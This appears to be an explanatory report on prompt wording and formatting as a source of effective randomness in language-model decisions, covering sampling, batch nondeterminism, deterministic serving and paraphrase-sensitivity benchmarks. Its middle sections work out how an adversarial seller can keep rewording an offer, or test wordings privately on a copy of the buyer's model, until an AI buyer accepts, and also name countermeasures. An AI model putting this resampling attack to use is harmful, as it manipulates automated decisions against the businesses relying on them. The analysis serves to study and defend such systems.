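# Prompt Wording and Formatting as a Source of Effective Randomness in Language-Model Decisions

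## What makes a model's answer vary

A large language model is a program that receives a text and produces a continuation of it. Businesses use these models to answer questions and make decisions, such as whether to grant a refund or accept a supplier's offer. A model may return the same decision every time it receives the same text, yet decide differently when someone rewrites that text without changing its meaning. *Effective randomness* is the spread of a model's decisions over such equivalent texts, treated as a probability distribution. It matters most when the writer gains from a particular decision, because the writer can submit new versions until one succeeds. Models also vary in more familiar ways, which have different causes and now have fairly good remedies.

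### Tokens, temperature and seed

A model handles text in *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, puts the typical vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder picks one token. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

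Suppose a firm has a model screen purchase offers and reply with one word: accept, decline or refer (to a manager). Assume each word is a single token, their scores for one offer are 2.0, 1.6 and 0, and all other tokens score too low to matter. The probability of a token is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the *temperature*. At T = 1 the weights are 7.39, 4.95 and 1.00, so the probabilities are 55.4% for accept, 37.1% for decline and 7.5% for refer. The decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1, then picks accept if the number is below 0.554, decline if it is from 0.554 to 0.925, and refer if it is higher. Three runs that draw 0.31, 0.72 and 0.95 therefore give three different answers to the same offer.

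A lower temperature favours the leading token, so at T = 0.5 the probability of accept rises to 68.1%. At temperature zero the decoder picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling, a method called *greedy decoding*, and the answer is accept every time. The scores have not changed, however, and accept still leads decline by only 0.4. That lead is the offer's *margin*, the distance between its score and the point where the decision changes.

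Sampled answers can repeat too. A computer generates "random" numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the *seed*, so the same seed produces the same 0.31, 0.72 and 0.95 again. Hydari and Iqbal describe the output as a sample from a distribution until someone fixes the state of the random-number generator. After that, it is a function of its inputs, provided that the model, text, decoder settings and numerical environment stay the same. The numerical environment is the hardest of these to keep the same.

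### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

*Run-to-run variation* means differences between answers to identical text, and it persists at temperature zero. It begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Each of a model's scores comes from a great many such sums.

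The order of addition changes mostly because of other people's traffic. To use their graphics processors (GPUs) fully, servers process many users' requests together in a *batch*, and the software divides each sum among the processor's units according to the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. When a request runs alone, two units share its row of four numbers and compute (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests run together, one unit adds the whole row from left to right. The other requests can therefore change the last digits of the sum, even though none of their numbers are included in it.

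In passages that Willison (2025) quotes from "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference", Horace He names varying load, and so varying batch size, as the main reason a model answers the same prompt differently. The essay appeared in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. Many engineers had blamed processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but He points out that a model's computation usually contains no atomic additions, the operations in which cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports this point with measurements on NVIDIA's processors. With two common software libraries, the computation repeated exactly unless the software called atomic functions. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*,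 Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the number and version of the GPUs also changed responses, especially in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps.

Even a request that runs alone can get a different answer depending on what the server processed before it. When a request begins with the same words as an earlier one, servers commonly reuse the cached intermediate results for that opening, which can lead to different rounding than computing them afresh. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this cause by running 80 multi-step tasks one request at a time, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. With reuse off, repeated runs produced identical tokens and reported probabilities in all ten configurations. With reuse on, the cached and fresh paths of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, diverged in 37.4% of tasks when the server stored the model's weights in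 16 bits, and in 82.5% when it stored them in four.

These percentages count any difference in the text of a long task, but most such differences don't change the final answer. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under realistic load. The two outputs typically matched for the first few hundred tokens, but soon after the first mismatch they had little in common, because each token depends on the ones before it. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The load changed the text of 790 solutions by one model and 484 by the other, but it changed only 33 (2.5%) and 16 (1.2%) of their final answers.

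In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 vary considerably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 vary much less. They infer that short answers are less affected than long ones. Rounding is therefore unlikely to change a one-word decision with a margin of 0.4, but it could change one with scores of 2.000 and 1.999. A seller who resends an identical offer at temperature zero is unlikely to get a different answer unless the options were nearly tied.

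### Serving that repeats exactly

The remedy that He proposed is *batch invariance*. Under the strict definition in *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026), an unchanged input must produce the same output, bit for bit, whatever the size of the batch, the other requests in it, or the input's position among them. To achieve this, He's team rewrote the relevant GPU routines, or *kernels*, so that each sum always runs in the same order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that 1,000 runs then produced identical output. However, the fixed order rules out some of the fastest ways to divide the work.

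Much of the engineering since then has aimed to recover the lost speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, built He's kernels into a deterministic mode within weeks. In one of their tests, ordinary serving produced as many as 18 different outputs over 50 trials, and the new mode produced one. They also tied a seed to each request so that sampled answers repeat above temperature zero. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens quickly, then re-check them in fixed-size blocks and discard any that fail. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the checking further by examining only tokens with a small margin, where rounding could change the choice. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries. Xin and colleagues observed that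 many fast kernels already give the same result in any batch, and that outputs vary because of how the server chooses among them, so they fix the few values that determine that choice.

| Work | Date | Reported cost against ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | September 2025 | 61.5% slower |
| LMSYS | September 2025 | 34.35% slower on average |
| Gond and colleagues | January 2026 | about 2% less output per second when one request in eleven needs determinism |
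| Zhao and colleagues | August 2026 | 32.6 against 19.4 milliseconds for one generation step |
| Xin and colleagues | November 2026 | 4 to 17% more time per token |

These figures can't be ranked against each other because they come from different models, machines and measures. Results for a single system also vary widely with the workload. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24 to 36% in most tests and by 56% in one. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and its rival vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as ordinary operation. Still, at least one large developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has made exact repetition standard in its own systems. It reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it uses batch-invariant kernels from training through to serving "with minimal performance overhead", though it gives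 no overall figure.

A deterministic mode does not always produce the same scores for the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's raw scores for the same text while varying the batch, the division of the prompt into chunks and the use of the cache. On Llama3.1-8B, three of four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang matched in every comparison, but on Gemma3-4B all four showed mismatches of every kind. A mismatch in the last bits need not change a decision. Qin and colleagues built their own serving program, with a machine-checked proof that scheduling and caching cannot affect its scores. New code can also reintroduce the problem. Bao and colleagues found that 19 of the 83 published AI-written GPU kernels they could test were not batch-invariant.

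All of these methods work only if the hardware, software and model version stay fixed, and a customer of a hosted service usually controls none of them. An operator who can keep them fixed can now remove run-to-run variation, though doing so takes extra resources.

### One offer in four surface forms

Every guarantee of this kind applies only to identical inputs. It doesn't cover two texts that differ by a comma, because the model turns them into different tokens and computes different scores. The exact text that a model receives, including its spacing, layout and order, is the input's *surface form*. Here is one purchase offer in four surface forms.

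| Surface form | Text | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | We offer 40 office chairs at 120 dollars each, delivered in 10 days, with a two-year warranty. Reply: (a) accept, (b) decline, (c) refer. | |
| Reworded | Our offer is 40 office chairs for 120 dollars apiece. Delivery takes 10 days, and the warranty lasts two years. Reply: (a) accept, (b) decline, (c) refer. | Every fact, the request, and the order and labels of the options |
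| Reformatted | We offer 40 office chairs at 120 dollars each; delivered in 10 days; with a two-year warranty. REPLY: 1. accept 2. decline 3. refer | Every word and its place; only separators, letter case and labels change |
| Options reordered | We offer 40 office chairs at 120 dollars each, delivered in 10 days, with a two-year warranty. Reply: (a) decline, (b) refer, (c) accept. | The whole offer, the layout and the set of options; each option changes its place and label |

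A model may treat all four differently, even though a careful buyer would not. If the rewording lowers the score of "accept" from 2.0 to 1.5 and leaves "decline" at 1.6, greedy decoding switches from accepting to declining, and a perfectly reproducible server will decline every time it receives that prompt.

Sellers can also use wording to add a claim, such as "Only 40 left," or to flatter, which may raise acceptances across all kinds of offers. Flattery that does this is systematic persuasion, because its effect has a consistent direction and a seller can learn it once and reuse it. Chance variation with wording has no dependable direction, so a rewrite that gets one offer accepted may get another rejected.

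### Flips and averages

Two measures describe how much a change of surface form matters, and they can disagree completely. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the decision changes between two surface forms of the same case. *Average sensitivity* is the amount by which a total, such as the approval rate, moves between them. Take ten offers, each in an original and a reworded form:

| Offers | Decision on the original | Decision on the rewording | Flips |
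|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | accept | accept | 0 |
| 4, 5 | accept | decline | 2 |
| 6, 7 | decline | accept | 2 |
| 8 | decline | refer | 1 |
| 9 | decline | decline | 0 |
| 10 | refer | refer | 0 |

Five of the ten decisions (50%) flip. The model accepts five offers in either form, so the approval rate stays at 50% and its average sensitivity is zero. In general, the approval rate cannot change by more than the flip rate, but it can change by much less, because flips towards acceptance cancel flips away from it.

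The same cancellation appears in run-to-run variation. In the experiment by Xin and colleagues, server load changed 33 of one model's final answers on 1,319 problems, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, a range of four problems. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed the changed answers and judged the system stable.

The right measure depends on who is using it. The firm that buys chairs all year may care mainly about its approval rate, while the seller of offer 6 cares about one decision, which changed from a refusal to an acceptance when the wording changed. That seller can keep trying new wordings, and each one is like another random draw from the model's decisions. This leaves open how much chance remains for someone who can change the text, even when identical text always gets an identical answer.

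## Why rewording a deterministic model works like drawing a new sample

When a seller picks a rewording at random, even a deterministic model accepts with a definite probability. Under one assumption about how rewording changes the model's scores, that probability is the same as if the model sampled its answer.

### The acceptance probability

Let x be an offer and f a deterministic model that answers yes or no to any text. Let T(x) be a random rewording of x, such as another language model might produce on request. (T stands for the rewriting here, not for temperature.) The offer's *acceptance probability* is

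p(x) = P(f(T(x)) = yes).

If the model accepts 12 of every 100 rewordings, p(x) is 12%. This figure depends on the rewriter as well as on the model and the offer, because a program that only swaps synonyms produces different texts from one that recasts whole sentences. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the simplest choice, treating every phrasing of a question as equally likely and averaging the model's answers over all of them.

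Their work also separates randomness in wording from randomness in sampling. Suppose the model still samples, and let q be its probability of answering yes to one particular wording. A standard identity, the law of total variance, then gives

p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q.

The average of q(1 − q) is the variance due to sampling, and the variance of q is the part due to wording. Suppose an offer has two equally likely wordings, with q = 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other. The total variance is 0.25, of which sampling contributes 0.24 and wording 0.01. At temperature zero, the two values of q become 1 and 0, so the total is still 0.25 but all of it comes from wording.

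Cox and colleagues found that answers to a new paraphrase of a question helped them predict whether GPT-3.5 was right more than further samples of the same phrasing did. They collected twelve answers to each trivia question and based their predictions on the spread of the answers. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is guessing). The AUROC was 0.835 with twelve samples of one phrasing and 0.874 with three samples of each of four paraphrases.

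For this reason, researchers have begun to use paraphrases as a baseline. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares the effects of targeted prompt edits with those of ordinary paraphrases. Of 14 effects that stood out against repeated samples, 12 did not stand out against paraphrases, although the two tests also used different statistics. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing model outputs, advises readers to treat each response as a draw from a probability distribution when small rephrasings change the output a lot.

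### When wording noise matches sampling noise

Suppose that only yes and no have a realistic chance. Let m be the margin with a sign attached, the score for yes minus the score for no, so that a refused offer has a negative m. At temperature 1 the probability of yes is

1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The decoder outputs yes if its random number u is below this probability, or equivalently if m is greater than ln(u / (1 − u)). This logarithm follows the *standard logistic distribution*, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, with somewhat heavier tails than the normal curve and about 76% of its values between −2 and 2. Sampling is therefore equivalent to adding logistic noise to the margin and checking whether the result is positive.

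Now set the temperature to zero and let the rewording supply the noise. Write the margin of a reworded offer as m + w, where m is the average over all rewordings and w is the amount by which this one differs. The model answers yes when m + w is positive, so

p(x) = P(w > −m) = 1 − F(−m) = F(m),

where F(t) is the probability that w is at most t. The last step holds because the noise is symmetric around zero. If w is logistic with scale 1, then F(m) is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), the same probability as before.

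Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, proved this result to explain how people who see only a model's answers can still estimate its confidence. Their result concerns the model's last layer, where each rewording produces a list of numbers equal to an average list plus noise. The matching probability is the one the model computes from the average list, which may differ from the one it computes from the original text. Their proof covers two answers, and they expect it to remain informative with more options if two are much more probable than the rest.

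If the noise w has scale s instead of 1, the acceptance probability becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−m/s)), which is the formula for sampling at temperature s. Rewording therefore acts like a second temperature that the operator's temperature setting does not control. For a model that also samples, Yang and colleagues combine the two scales as the square root of the sum of their squares. If both are 1, the combined scale is about 1.41, and an offer with a margin of −2 succeeds about 20% of the time instead of 12%.

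### Tests of the logistic assumption

Yang and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral-7B, all small models from 2023, on three sets of multiple-choice science questions. A separate copy of the same model usually wrote the rewordings. It received the question without the answer options and followed one of four instructions: replace words with synonyms, rephrase, paraphrase more freely, or add detail.

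In a direct check of the assumption, the noise in Mistral-7B's margin across 100 rewordings was close to the standard logistic curve. The published plot covers one model, one set of questions and one instruction (the expansion). A sample of 100 is also too small to measure rare outcomes well, since an event with a probability of 0.7% would occur less than once on average.

Their other results suggest that the match is only approximate. If the two probabilities were equal for every question, they would predict the model's errors equally well, but on the harder ARC-Challenge questions, Mistral-7B's internal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.741, while agreement among expanded rewordings had one of 0.847. Accuracy also fell, from 74.2% on the original questions to 60.2% for the most frequent answer across rewordings. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewrites destroyed the meaning of the question.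 One original question asks which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically, and the expanded version adds that the change happens "through enzyme secretion". Some of the measured noise therefore came from changed content.

A larger model also departs from strict equality. In *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Gemma-2-27B judged whether various factors raise or lower an outcome, such as a person's income. Variation across paraphrases was a better measure of its uncertainty than the spread of its token probabilities, with an average AUROC of 0.714 against 0.661. It seems safer to keep the general formula and measure the average margin and the scale for each model and rewriter.

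### How a change of surface moves the scores

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) helps explain where the noise comes from. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the text into a new list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Liu and Chu compared the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning in 11 small open models and found that the models moved these prompts apart. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between them grew from almost zero to about 70. An image classifier, by contrast, brought pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. When Liu and Chu made the hidden states of two prompts identical at one layer, the language model became less sensitive to wording, which is good evidence that the distance is a cause of the sensitivity.

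The size of the displacement depends on the kind of edit. In one comparison on Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the hidden state most, followed by changes to spacing, letter case and punctuation, and then by word substitutions. Typing errors break up familiar tokens, while a word substitution leaves most tokens unchanged. The scale s may therefore be smaller for a seller who makes only polished paraphrases.

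Distance alone does not determine the decision. Liu and Chu derive an upper limit on the change in a token's log probability, which is the distance between the two states multiplied by the model's sensitivity at that point. The actual change can be much smaller than this limit. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tried a similar linear estimate on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to predict which rewrites would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Its AUROC was 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the original margin alone. They also showed that the direction of a displacement matters as well as its size, so one rewrite can move the hidden state a long way without changing the answer, while another that moves it just as far changes it.

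Scores can also move together. In nine of the 11 models that Liu and Chu tested, the prompt template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. A template that raises the scores for yes and no equally does not change the margin between them. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared answer options in their original wording with the paraphrases that scored best. In one test, paraphrasing raised the log-likelihood of wrong options by 1.79 on average and that of right options by 1.50, so the average gap between them changed by only 0.29. The gap may have changed more on individual questions, since gains and losses cancel in an average. Estimating s therefore requires measuring the margin in each case.

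### Repeated tries and when to stop

If a seller's tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one acceptance in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because the seller fails only if every try fails. With noise of scale 1, an offer with a margin of −2 has a 12% chance per try and a 72% chance within ten. An offer with a margin of −5 has a 0.7% chance per try, 6.5% within ten and 49% within a hundred. Other scales give very different results:

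| Average margin | Scale of wording noise | One try | Ten tries | A hundred tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 16.6% | 83.7% |
| −2 | 1 | 11.9% | 71.9% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2 | 26.9% | 95.6% | over 99.9% |
| −5 | 0.5 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| −5 | 1 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 48.9% |
| −5 | 2 | 7.6% | 54.6% | over 99.9% |

The average number of tries up to and including the first acceptance is 1/p, or 1 + e^(−m) at scale 1. A margin of −2 takes about 8 tries on average, and a margin of −5 takes about 149. For firm refusals, each further one-point drop in the margin multiplies the average number of tries the seller needs by about 2.7.

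If an acceptance is worth G to the seller and each try costs c, the seller should keep trying while the average gain from one more try, pG, exceeds c. If the seller knows p and the tries are independent, a refusal doesn't change this calculation, so a seller who was right to start should continue until the model accepts. The expected profit is then G − c/p. With a gain of 100 dollars and a cost of one cent per try, trying pays whenever p is above 0.01%, which at scale 1 means any margin above about −9.2. At a margin of −5, the seller would spend about 1.49 dollars on average to gain 100.

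Sellers rarely know p, and it differs between offers. Suppose that half of a seller's offers have p = 0 and half have p = 0.1. For the average p of 0.05, the formula gives a 64% chance of success within twenty tries. But none of the first half succeed and 88% of the second half do, so the overall success rate is 44%. Differences in p between offers always make the overall success rate lower than the formula gives for the average p, because (1 − p)^k is convex in p, so the average failure rate is higher than the failure rate at the average p.

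*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for models that made many attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over problems improved much more slowly, following a power of the number of attempts, because a few problems had a tiny chance of success on any attempt. These attempts were repeated samples, but the same arithmetic applies to rewordings. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, 4.8% of offers fail all twenty tries, whereas an offer with p = 0.5 would do so about once in a million.

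A seller who does not know p should also learn from each refusal. Suppose the seller with two kinds of offer gains 100 dollars from a success and each try costs one dollar. After n refusals, the chance that the offer is of the kind that can succeed is 0.9^n / (1 + 0.9^n), and the expected p is a tenth of that. The expected p starts at 5% and falls to 1.08% after 20 refusals and 0.99% after 21. Another try is then worth less than the dollar it costs, so the seller should give up. A seller who wrongly assumed that every offer had a p of 5% would value each try at 5 dollars and never give up.

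### Where the analogy fails

Sampling noise changes on every run, but the effect of wording is fixed for a given text. Resending a refused text is useless, but an accepted one will be accepted again as long as the model and the rest of its input stay the same. A seller with a copy of the buyer's model can therefore test thousands of versions in private and send only one that the model accepted, so the buyer sees one offer and one acceptance. This is more reliable when the server always returns the same output for the same input.

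The winning text may stop working if any other part of the prompt changes. Hu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B reworded questions with the answer options in four orders. Among questions the model answered correctly in their original wording, 32 rewrites caused an error in at least one order. Of these, 28 caused an error in only one order, and none did in all four. A seller's copy probably has to match the buyer's whole prompt, including instructions the seller may not be able to see.

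Wording noise may also have a limit. The logistic curve never reaches zero, so the formula gives even a terrible offer some chance. But only finitely many reasonable texts of a given length describe an offer, and one of them must produce the largest shift. If no rewording moves the margin by more than 3, an offer at −5 will never succeed, although the formula gives it a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. The check with 100 rewordings could not show whether such a limit exists. The figures are more reliable for offers near the boundary than for firm refusals. They also matter more there, since that is where most flips happen. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found the highest flip rates among the quarter of cases with the smallest margins in all six models it tested.

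Ten rewordings are rarely ten independent tries. A single rewriter tends to repeat phrases and sentence patterns, and similar texts are likely to get similar margins. In an extreme case, ten rewordings of an offer at −2 might fall into two groups of five, with every rewording in a group getting the same answer. The seller would then have only two independent tries, and a 22% chance of success instead of 72%.

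Finally, the average effect of an edit may not be zero. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) added unrelated sentences to yes-or-no questions about pictures and recorded the margin before and after. For the small model LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark, the new margin was about 0.55 times the old one minus 1.05, a fit that explained 90% of the variation. On this line, a yes with an original margin below about 1.9 became a no. A no with a margin of −2 moved only to about −2.15, so further unrelated sentences would seldom have turned it into a yes. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention, the mechanism that weighs the parts of a model's input. The weights must sum to one, so added text reduces the weight on the evidence, and it also shifts the margin through its own contribution.

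Unrelated sentences add content, so they are not strictly rewordings, but a wordier version of an offer could have a similar effect. A consistent push towards acceptance would count as systematic persuasion, so an estimate of effective randomness should exclude it.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured shared wording effects of this kind in five models that answer questions about images. Users pressed each model to abandon a correct answer, using four wordings for each type of pressure. The wording changed the log-odds of abandoning the answer with a standard deviation of 0.45, which is less than half the spread between types of pressure and about a quarter of the standard deviation of logistic noise of scale 1 (1.81). However, 0.45 describes how a wording changes the rate across many questions, and the scatter for a single question could be much larger.

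### What a seller needs

*Resampling by rewording* means submitting the same offer with new wording or formatting until the model gives the decision the submitter wants. This report calls the submitter the *adversary*, though it may be an ordinary supplier. The method depends on four conditions.

The adversary must control the text. If a buyer copies the price, quantity and delivery date into its own form, the seller has little left to vary.

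Repeated rewording is worthwhile only if each try takes little effort compared with the gain. Writing new versions by hand takes time, but software makes them easy to produce. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that rewrites text in simpler language, at greater length, in the voice of an invented person, or by translating it into another language and back. Translating through a more distant language changes the text more, so the user can adjust how strongly it is rewritten.

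If the buyer's system recognises a reworded offer as one it has already declined and keeps the earlier decision, the seller gets only one try. A seller with a private copy of the model can avoid this obstacle by testing different wordings on the copy, where the buyer cannot see the refusals.

Rewording an offer until the buyer accepts it works only if one acceptance is binding. If the buyer required a second, independent acceptance, the chance that an offer at −2 succeeds would fall from 11.9% to 1.4% per try. Averaging the decision over several rewordings that the buyer chooses works on the same principle.

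### Wording as evidence about the speaker

The argument so far treats any change of decision under rewording as a defect. Some psychologists dispute this for people. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information. They call descriptions *information equivalent* only if the listener can draw no relevant inference from the speaker's choice between them.

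*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that a speaker's choice of wording carries information. In one experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one and then had to set down "a half-empty cup". They tended to choose the cup that had been full. In another, people describing a research team to its manager were more likely to count its successes if the team was strong and its failures if it was weak. A favourable description is thus also an implicit recommendation, and a listener who ignores the wording loses that information. A model that learned from human writing may have learned the same regularities. A supplier who writes that 48 of its last 50 deliveries were on time, rather than that two were late, may be revealing that 48 is a good record in its trade.

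McKenzie and colleagues add that preferences are often incomplete. A buyer may value a hat somewhere between 10 and 20 dollars without an exact figure in mind. At 15 dollars, neither buying nor declining is a mistake, so a buyer who accepts under one description and declines under another has not necessarily made an error.

Both arguments are weaker when the speaker is an adversary. Wording is evidence only when speakers choose it for ordinary reasons, and a seller who tries fifty versions sends the one that worked best. People seem to allow for this. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) found in six experiments with 1,211 participants that framing consistently influenced participants less when the speaker was a competitor than when the speaker was a collaborator.

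Sellers can exploit incomplete preferences in a different way. If the buyer's answer at any price from 10 to 20 dollars depends on the wording, a seller who can resample the wording will charge close to 20 every time. Each purchase is defensible, but the buyer misses the lower prices it would have had from a seller who did not search for a favorable wording. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that inconsistent choices can be harmless individually but harmful in combination.

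It is less clear that models treat wording as evidence the way people do. If wording stands in for missing facts, its influence should shrink when the facts are available. McKenzie and colleagues report that people who knew basketball well were much less affected by whether a player "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, presumably because they already knew what was typical. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models open up to four cards of extra information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Gain or loss wording still affected the choices of most of the models. In two of them, the share of safe choices differed by 28 to 66 percentage points between the wordings. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that the models were using the wording to fill gaps in their knowledge, because McKenzie and colleagues doubt that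 information leaked by the wording explains choices in this kind of gamble even in people. The study also left out reasoning models, which earlier work had found largely insensitive to such framing.

The objection is most persuasive when responses shift in a consistent direction, such as toward greater trust in a supplier who writes confidently. It does not explain the rewrites that misled Qwen3-32B in only one order of the answer options. The wording, and therefore any information it gave about the speaker, was the same in every order.

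## Benchmark tests of wording and formatting

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which makes it convenient for measuring how often wording and layout change a model's answers. Researchers reword or reformat each question without changing its content, then compare the results. Individual answers change fairly often, but accuracy usually changes much less. Researchers dispute how much of the larger swings in accuracy came from the scoring method.

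### Separators, spacing and letter case

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested formatting changes alone. They wrote a small grammar that divides a prompt's layout into parts, such as the letter case of a label like "Passage", the separator after it, the space between fields, and the style of item numbers ("(A)" or "[A]"). Varying these parts produces many formats for the same task. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten formats and measured the *spread*, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

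Testing every format on every question is expensive, so the tool FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling. It keeps an estimate of each format's accuracy and the uncertainty of that estimate. At each step it draws one plausible accuracy for every format, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates the estimate. A format with few tests has a wide range of plausible accuracies and sometimes gets a high draw, so the tool tests it again until its accuracy is clearer. FormatSpread uses half its testing budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. It needs only the model's outputs, and a search over 320 formats with GPT-3.5 cost less than 10 dollars per task on average.

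The median spread in accuracy between formats was 7.5 percentage points across the open models and settings. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points between equivalent formats. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. This inconsistency looks more like chance variation than persuasion, because a seller could not learn one good format and use it on every buyer's model.

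Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, proposed that evaluators treat a prompt's surface forms as random draws and report the mean and variance of accuracy over them. They consider an estimated mean reliable if it has at least a 90% chance of being within one percentage point of the true mean. They tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 100 draws. The models' score ranges often overlapped, so an evaluator could have changed how the models ranked by choosing the prompt.

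### Accuracy and single answers in recent tests

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of prompt changes. Word-level changes included typing errors, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt. Other changes added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, or used paraphrases written by GPT-4o. A language model checked samples of every kind of change, and three human experts also checked the kinds most likely to damage the meaning. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question kept all its crucial information.

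The table gives the accuracy each model lost under the most damaging change of each kind, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
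| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure comes from the worst change of its kind, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. Paraphrases, the changes closest to what a careful seller would send, lowered the score of every model except GPT-5 by less than 1.2 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to paraphrase, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its losses could be smaller in ordinary use.

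Romanou and colleagues used the law of total variance to split the variance of correctness into variance between questions and variance within questions. The variance within questions, which comes from changes in surface form, made up roughly half of the total in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones.

Suppose a model always gets six of ten questions right, always gets two wrong, and gets the other two right in half of their surface forms. Its accuracy is 70%, the total variance is 0.21, and the variance within questions is 0.05, or 24% of the total. A within-question share of a quarter thus corresponds to about one question in five behaving like a coin toss. At the same accuracy, a share of a half would require about two in five. Paraphrases alone would probably give smaller shares, because the measured shares also include the effects of typing errors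 and padding.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used only paraphrases and counted changes question by question. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. The researchers discarded rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. Human annotators then compared about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the filter 92 to 98% of the time. Thirteen models answered the questions with deterministic decoding, so sampling could not cause the differences.

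Accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within five points of that on the originals, and the difference never exceeded 7.3 points. Individual answers changed much more often. In the table, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems. The accuracy column compares the original question with the majority result over all its versions.

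| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy | Original result differs from the majority | At least two different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | +0.1 points | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | −1.2 points | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | −0.4 points | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA | 0.0 points | 23.1% | 39.2% |
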